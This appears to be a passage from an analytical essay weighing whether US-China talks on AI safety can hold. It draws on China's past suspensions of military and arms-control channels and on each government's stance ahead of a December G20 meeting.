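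The sceptics can cite a longer history. China cut several military channels with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan, and said that Washington had to create the conditions for them to resume. Both decisions came after Xi announced the GSI. In each case China withdrew contact meant to reduce danger because the United States had offended it, which is hard to reconcile with a doctrine that recommends dialogue for such disputes.

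They can add that what China has accepted since then commits it to little. A dialogue can go on for years without a result, and a government can leave a phone unanswered. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for human control without defining it or offering a way to check it. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford collection of specialists' views, refers to the "uncertain promise" of the channels announced in May.

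But much of the delay has nothing to do with Chinese doctrine. Trump opposes global rules and wants to keep the American lead in AI. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese commentators suspected Washington had asked for the AI talks because it feared losing its advantage. Two governments with these views would struggle to agree on a binding limit even if neither had a security doctrine.

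Samm Sacks, also of Johns Hopkins, set a lower standard before the September summit. She thought a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but Trump and Xi needed only to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries, which would give their officials room to work. By that standard, the talks have begun well. The evidence so far supports the hopeful view on talks and warnings, where China has recently dropped its conditions. That view is still untested on limits, because neither government has offered any.

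Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will also discuss the tariff truce. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new chip controls and the unfinished tariff deal to strain relations. A dispute over either would show whether Beijing keeps the AI channel open when relations worsen, which it did not do with its military channels in 2022.
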